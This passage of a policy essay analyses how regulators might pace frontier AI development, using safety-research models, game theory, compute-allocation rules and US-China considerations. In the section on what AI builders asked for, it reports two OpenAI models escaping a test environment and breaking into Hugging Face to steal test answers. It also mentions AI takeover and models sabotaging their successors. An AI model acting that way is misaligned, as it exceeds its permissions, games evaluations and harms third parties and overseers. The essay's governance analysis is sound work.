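Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it made the decisions itself, using only what it knows. That pace becomes the limit, and the regulator revises it as it learns more. The company may go slower without penalty, but not faster.

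They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however much keener than society it is to gamble. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule beats the regulator's own best path. If it knows more, it sometimes holds back, but only when the news is bad enough to stop even a company that suffers only part of the harm. Society then has even more reason to stop, so the result is at least as good as the regulator's own path.

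A tax can do worse. In the example, a tax of 2.5 a year would make this company hold back exactly when society wants it to. But a company that already suffered the full harm would expect to gain only 2 a year from a step with a 60% chance of being safe, so the same tax would stop it from taking that step, even though the step is good for society.

#### Why the regulator keeps to the limit

A rule does little good if companies expect the regulator to change it. Suppose the regulator rewarded a company for scaling up all the way to the limit. That would discourage the company from stopping when it got bad news, so the regulator would later want to cancel the reward. A speed limit avoids this problem because the regulator would still choose it at every later date, given the information available by then. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, a speed limit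 is the only rule that both gives the best guarantee and leaves the regulator with no reason to abandon it.

This assumes the regulator wants what is good for society. A regulator who gives in to lobbying, or fears falling behind another country, may still lift the limit. The guarantee covers surprises about the company but not mistakes about the technology, so if the regulator badly underestimates the danger, the limit will be too high.

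Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to cases where waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. They assume that making it safer is no easier, and may be harder, at a larger scale. That assumption favours waiting early, whereas Christiano expects safety work to go better near the end. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for speed limits, but not for slowing down at every stage. They think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because scaling since then has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

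### How much safety research a promise requires

Gan calculates how much a limited delay could improve safety. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that document's worked example, this period lasts 18 months if development continues at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over.

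At full speed, a company in the model uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for research that makes AI more capable, and 5% for safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months. AI also speeds up the research that produces its successors, so progress starts slowly and then accelerates sharply. The company covers the second half of the capability range in the last three months, when three-quarters of the danger occurs.

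Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. When safety gets its usual 5% of computing power, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Putting all the computing power into safety gives researchers twenty times as much, but they learn only 2.7 times as fast because each addition helps less than the one before.

The regulator promises to keep the whole industry's hazard below a *risk ceiling* of 0.0492 a month, or roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe in any month. It also promises a *development deadline*, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The limit is 12 months because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

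Gan then checks whether anyone could keep both promises:

1. Without any safety knowledge, simply operating the final system would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times, because 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is roughly 57.
3. With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
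4. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of delay.

The promises look compatible, with some margin. If safety research were less productive, the 17.2 months would grow, reaching 30 at 57% of the assumed productivity. Below that level, no rule could keep both promises. Productivity above it doesn't guarantee that a rule can keep both, because a company that used all its computing power for safety would never build the final system.

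A policy can stay under the hazard ceiling and still be very dangerous. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policies Gan studies are much safer because their hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

### Learn first, then repeat the original path

Under Gan's main policy, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months and doesn't make AI more capable. It then develops AI along the same path it would have followed at full speed, but one year later.

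This is possible because computing power has quadrupled during the year. The company can match its original research speed with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and it puts the other 87.5% into safety. The policy therefore makes the stored computing power useful for safety rather than dangerous, provided somebody stops the company from using it to speed up AI development.

The 5.8 halvings cover only the state risk of the final system. In Gan's scenario, step risk doubles the final hazard, so the company needs one more halving, or 6.8 in all. It can achieve this if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the first year provides 2.8 halvings and the next 18 months provide 4.

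The policy then leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. The 8% allows for disappointing research, and if research is as productive as assumed, the risk is 2%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would get from AI services over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, but most of the five-year value comes after that.

Gan also considers less expensive versions. In this table, safety research is as productive as assumed:

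| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Service value lost over two years | Service value lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | none | none |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to 5% for safety | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

Learning for 12 months and then returning to 5% for safety exceeds the ceiling near the end. Learning for 7.5 months barely stays within it, so the regulator would have to be confident that research is as productive as assumed.

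The service figures leave out people who die while waiting for medicine that the final system might provide. At today's death rate, about 0.8% of the world's population would die during a year's delay, though the woman of fifty would very probably live through it. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept that loss if the delay lowers the risk by 70 percentage points, or even by five. But a patient with six months to live would lose any chance of benefiting.

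#### If the company races to catch up

Suppose instead that the company pauses for 12 months at the start and then puts the usual 50% of its computing power, which is much larger by then, into capability research. It then progresses faster than it originally would have and makes up almost seven of the twelve months, so the final system arrives only 5.2 months late. That is close to Christiano's guess that about half of a change in timing now is undone later.

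In Gan's model, this rush isn't always harmful. Suppose safety research achieves nothing. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the company spends less time operating its most dangerous systems. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, by about eight points if it starts in month 15, because the company spends the year holding a system that is already dangerous.

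These results assume that step risk doesn't depend on the pace. If it rises with the pace, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, even an early pause could backfire.

Stored computing power also helps anyone who wants to break an agreement to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started after two years of growth in computing power. Other countries would then have less time to respond.

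### Which month to choose

Gan's formula for the value of a short pause makes the trade-off explicit. If development afterwards continues along the same path at the same pace,

hazard removed per month of pause = m × A − w

where m is the fraction by which a month of research reduces later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current system. At the start of the period, with the usual 5% for safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As the company advances, A shrinks because less danger lies ahead, and w grows because the current system is more dangerous. From month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good. If the company moves the paused research's computing power into safety, pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7.

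Earlier months are therefore worth more in the basic scenario. This is compatible with Christiano's view because Gan's first month is already close to dangerous capability. Gan compares months within that final period, while Christiano compares the whole period with the years before it. If both are right, the best time to slow down is at the beginning of the final period.

Christiano's reasons could still favour a later date within those 18 months. Safety research may become more productive as AI improves, and methods that work on early systems may not work on later ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves research computing power into safety, after which the company follows the original path:

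| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| tripled | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| unchanged | half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| tripled | half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if research improves *and* early knowledge goes out of date, and even then it lowers the risk by only three percentage points. If research doesn't improve and all early knowledge stays useful, waiting raises the risk by more than that. Gan's formula then gives a risk of about 24% for a pause that starts in month 9.2, compared with 15% for one that starts immediately. Someone who doesn't know which case is true should therefore lean towards pausing early in this period.

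A risk ceiling also limits when the pause can start, because a later pause can't undo an earlier violation. In the case where waiting helps most, a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month allows the pause to start only between months 13.5 and 15.8. Researchers learn too little from an earlier pause to protect the final systems, and the hazard passes the ceiling before a later one begins.

The AI Futures Project also wants most of the delay to come late, when the dangers are greatest and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. That is reasonable if the AI does help, but if safety research achieves nothing, extra time with highly capable systems only adds danger.

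### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan works backwards from an example by the AI Futures Project. The group suggests that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40% without letting China take the lead. Gan assumes this reduction comes from a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive research would have to be to achieve it. The result, 8.3% a month, therefore depends on one group's judgment and Gan's own assumption about the pause. The group offered its figures only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

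Other people think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts it at 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk is 10% and the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, the feasibility calculation doesn't change. The main policy would still reduce five-year services by 13%, but it could lower the risk by at most ten percentage points.

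A slower start to the final stretch makes safety easier to achieve but increases losses. If the final stretch lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the main policy works even when research is only 59% as productive as assumed. But customers wait 48 months for any services, and the five-year loss rises to 43%.

The assumption that early lessons stay useful matters more. If half of what researchers learn is out of date by the end, the main policy needs research to be 7% more productive than assumed. Researchers can partly test this assumption now by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

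If research turns out to be half as productive as assumed, the regulator has to break one of the promises. In one version of Gan's model, a company that obeys the ceiling as far as it can then falls 25 months behind instead of 12, or 52 months behind at a quarter of the assumed productivity. That much extra time with dangerous systems can even raise the total risk. A pause of fixed length still ends on schedule, but the risk is higher than planned because researchers have learned less by then.

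### The brake has to come first

In both models, going fast and then slowing down works only if somebody already has the means to slow development. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, nobody can reverse a step in scale, so a limit imposed after a dangerous step is too late. In Gan's scenario, the hazard at full speed passes the ceiling in month 13.1, and a pause with the usual safety research stops being worthwhile in month 15.9. A government that began preparing only when the hazard passed the ceiling would have less than three months to pass a law, hire inspectors and stop development.

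Bostrom's plan to hurry and then pause depends on the same condition, which is easy to overlook because promising to slow down later requires no sacrifice today.

In Gan's figures, waiting helps most in a case where a pause now leaves a 30% risk and a pause in month 9.2 leaves 27%. If the later pause never happens, the risk is 75%. Someone who could certainly pause now should therefore wait only if the later pause is at least 94% likely to happen.

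Few political promises are that reliable. The AI Futures Project warns that a government might change its mind before the time chosen for slowing down, or that people might not agree that AI had reached one dangerous level until it had passed the next. It therefore wants governments and companies to practise slowing down before they need to.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate competently in case they need to later. This should appeal to many people who want speed. They lose little if AI turns out to be safe, because a regulator who is ready to slow development doesn't have to, and this preparation makes their plan to go fast first defensible if AI turns out to be dangerous.

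## Who could set the pace of AI development, and how

Slowing AI development requires deciding who gives the order and what it requires companies to do. Some of the people who would receive that order say they want it, including senior staff at the leading AI companies, who have argued since the summer of 2026 that development may have to slow down and that no company can do this alone.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

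Imagine two AI companies competing for a market worth 100 units. If they work at the same speed, each gets half. If one races while the other goes slowly, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the whole market is 10% if both go slowly, 30% if one races and 40% if both race. Multiplying each company's share by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives what it can expect:

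| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A 45, B 45 | A 14, B 56 |
| A races | A 56, B 14 | A 30, B 30 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 56 by racing and 45 by going slowly. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 14 by going slowly. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 30, although each would have had 45 if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to both companies and countries.

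The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. If A believed that racing alone carried a risk of more than 44%, it would expect less than 45 from racing, so it would prefer to go slowly as long as B did too. It would then need a way to check that B was going slowly.

Inspections can also change the result when the companies are less worried. Suppose inspectors impose a 20-unit fine on any company they catch racing. If they catch more than 55% of racers, the expected fine for racing is more than the 11 units a company gains by racing against a slow rival. If they catch more than 80%, going slowly is the better choice even against a rival that races.

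Companies can still slow down briefly on their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach in July 2026 forced the company to pause model training. The dilemma applies to delays long enough for a rival to take the lead.

### How far AI already speeds up its own development

A lead matters more if AI does much of the research, because the company with the best model can use it to build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed public figures. By May, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

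Anthropic says that counting lines of code almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

AI is better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. To test judgement, the company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time.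 In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The work that stays at human speed limits the overall gain. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

This is *Amdahl's law*, which comes from computing. If AI does 80% of the work eight times faster, the whole job goes only 3.3 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times faster. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

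That limit may be receding. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei knows the evidence well but also has a commercial interest in how capable people think the company's models are.

Daily life would speed up much less. Anthropic points out that even an AI that built its own successors could not "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". This supports premise 2 of the self-defeat argument.

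### What the people building AI have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories ask only that the US government support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. A policy expert who had talked to many of them told Nolan (2026) that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

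The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August. In an earlier copy of the list, which akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed the breach that led to its pause in training. Two of its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The models did little damage, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

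Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Its conditions were demanding, since several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same rules and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts and ends a pause and who settles disputes. If these conditions were met, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause when its rivals did. In the payoff table, a promise to match the other company leaves only the two boxes in which both do the same thing, and both companies prefer the one in which they go slowly.

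Amodei's position changed a good deal during 2026. In January, he described humanity's passage through powerful AI as inevitable in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), and he doubted that anyone could enforce a slowdown. In September, he called for one because of the speed at which AI was improving itself and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

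He said he had thought a pause pointless in 2023 because studying the AI of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Christiano had given much the same reason for expecting late years to be worth more than early ones.

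This explains why Amodei now values the time, but it doesn't answer his January doubt about enforcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. A pause that every country could verify would remove the first objection but not the other two. That makes it less clear how firmly Anthropic would keep to what it said in June.

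Amodei instead wants *pacing*, meaning that companies keep developing AI but take long enough to make each system safe. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the idea is popular because AI is moving so fast, but warns that nobody knows what it means in practice. This vagueness lets opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits no actual rule would bring.

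### What companies have done without a new law

Amodei's plan starts with *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. Some bank supervisors already work this way. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its promises, including any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals and has begun working with such evaluators.

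The next step, an agreement on limits among companies in democratic countries, is legally harder because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify.

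Washington chose a looser arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but companies mostly police themselves. Because there is no penalty for breaking the agreement, it doesn't change the companies' payoffs. The evaluators could still be useful, because companies may find it easier to hold back if they can see what their rivals are doing.

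On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first stage of training will start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

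Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down a little. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, compared with the company's own 14. We would expect that gap from the payoff table, since a company can accept a much longer wait if its rivals have to wait too.

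### Four rules a government could impose

The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan used to test a limited delay, has suggested four rules for American companies. The numbers are only examples:

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies can stockpile training data beforehand, and engineers can still make models run more efficiently |
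| Fixed shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less dangerous |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Models must be at least nine months old | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Each company stays below a 1% existential risk a month | Assessors have to estimate the risk, and companies will put pressure on them |

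The AI Futures Project would use a pause only as a stopgap, then choose either fixed shares or the rule about older models, and eventually move to a limit on risk.

Safety research can also make AI more capable, so a company could use its fixed share of computing power to improve its products. To discourage this, the group proposes making companies publish nearly all the research that counts towards the 25%. A company that improved its products this way would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, and they would learn less from those experiments about their most advanced systems. The group therefore suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share once the rules work.

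Whether customers should keep so much computing power is also debatable. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, could lower a 75% risk of catastrophe to 51% without delaying AI.

The rule about older models works like Anthropic's 14-day wait but lasts much longer. Say a company builds a new model every 120 days, and each model starts helping with the next as soon as it is ready. The table shows the most time a wait could add, assuming research stops until the wait is over. In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model and lose less time.

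| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Time per model, normally 120 days | Time per model, normally 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days | 44 days |
| 90 days | 210 days | 120 days |
| Nine months | about 390 days | about 300 days |

A 14-day wait adds at most 12% to the time between models if they come every 120 days, but almost 50% if AI research speeds up until they come every 30. The rule therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should find the rule easy to accept, because they would expect it to change little. The wait also delays the point at which a new model could sabotage the training of its successor.

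A limit on risk comes closest to what the regulator wants, because it lets a company go faster if it finds a safer method. But the example limit of 1% a month is very high. If each of three companies runs that risk every month, the combined risk is about 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30 months, so a regulator who gives companies more time also has to lower the monthly limit to keep the total risk from rising. The group compares the limit with aviation, where regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and an AI failure could kill everyone.

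#### Counting the computers

A company can easily evade all these rules if it can do forbidden research on computers that nobody is watching. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland, also at the AI Futures Project, thinks almost any plan short of switching off the chips would need such checks.

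*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company records every job that runs on its chips, sorts the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publishes the totals. Research that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research, so a company can't get around the rule by calling its work safety research. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases are borderline.

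In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable and 19% on customers. They propose limiting capability work to 15%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to prepare something more durable.

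### Would China take the lead?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would carry on. A domestic slowdown can therefore last only as long as the American lead, and the AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind. But the group expects China to need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because China's progress comes partly from using American methods and training on the outputs of American models, and so would slow too.

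Faster development also gives China more to steal. The group thinks American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so China might get any superhuman AI soon after the companies build it. If the companies used a slower period to improve security, they could end it with a larger lead than if they had raced.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American lead is in computing power, which is about nine times China's. If China has 1 unit of computing power and America has 9, American companies obeying a 15% cap could still use 1.35 units to make AI more capable. China would use 0.64 units if it devoted 64% of its computing power to this, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example.

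Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies compete with one another. If three American companies split the 1.35 units equally, each has 0.45, less than China's 0.64. Export controls on chips might also fail. An American cap would therefore be safer if the companies could combine their research in an emergency, though that would create a very powerful organisation.

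An agreement with China would allow a much longer delay. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, American and Chinese action postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group acknowledges that computing power could pile up during such an agreement and cause very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. Its remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", a term that alludes to nuclear deterrence.

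Verification is the main obstacle. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that arms-control treaties took decades of work on inspections and trust. IFP, a think tank that generally wants faster scientific and technological progress, nevertheless recommends that the US government start preparing verification measures through its existing talks with China. The two governments have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a far smaller measure than a ten-year delay, but it would not slow either side's progress.

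### Who should have the power to slow AI?

Anyone who can slow AI development can also abuse that power. A government might hold back a company it dislikes and leave its friends alone. American officials intervened in the summer of 2026 under few published rules. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. These cases show that a government can act quickly, but they concerned access to finished models. A company that can't sell a model may still use it to build the next one.

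Simple rules are harder to abuse. A cap on computing power applies equally to every company, but an assessor can overstate one company's risk and call it a matter of judgement. This is a good reason to start with fixed shares, even if a well-run limit on risk would be better. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes letting the government block dangerous models, but only for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that worsens these dangers. He also argues that it isn't safe to entrust such powerful AI entirely to either governments or companies.

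Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should have any say in regulating itself. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down. A company in the lead may gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up, which is a good reason for somebody else to write them. This possible advantage doesn't refute Amodei's argument, and Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, both responded favourably.

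Voters seem willing to support a slower pace. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Most people in every party and age group chose "too fast". In the Future of Life Institute's polling a year earlier, 64% wanted proof that superintelligence was safe before anyone built it.

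Neither result shows how much delay people would accept, or what they would give up for it. People may say "too fast" because they worry about their jobs or data centres, and a slowdown designed to prevent an AI takeover might not help with either. The polls also leave out the rest of the world, and Häggström thinks the builders of superintelligence need its consent. They do suggest that a government could not claim to be following the public's wishes if it let AI development continue at full speed.

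### What people would lose

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before others found a cure, so he knows the harm delay can do. A one-year delay would probably do the woman of fifty little harm, but the ten-year delay in *AI 2040* would do far more. At the present death rate, about 620 million people would die during those ten years. Some of them might have lived if a safe superintelligence had arrived in 2030. Such a delay is easiest to defend if the danger in 2030 would be high and researchers would use the time to reduce it substantially.

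Slowing down also has a financial cost. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on hopes for AI. But companies that slow down can still sell what they have already built. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving computing power out of capability research raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Users would get more of today's AI but wait longer for the next version, and investors would lose mainly if stock prices already reflected expectations of rapid progress.

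Governments could also make up some of the lost time by speeding up other steps, such as drug approval. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. Amodei wants to slow AI development while speeding up medicine, for example by letting reliable computer predictions replace some animal tests. If a slowdown delayed the discovery of the woman's cure by a year but reforms cut approval from eight years to five, she would get it two years earlier than under the present system.

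Governments could make the same reforms without slowing AI, and then she would get the cure three years earlier. The slowdown would still delay it by a year. But testing may cause more of the wait for an ageing cure than AI development does, because nobody can be sure what a drug does over several decades until people have taken it for that long.
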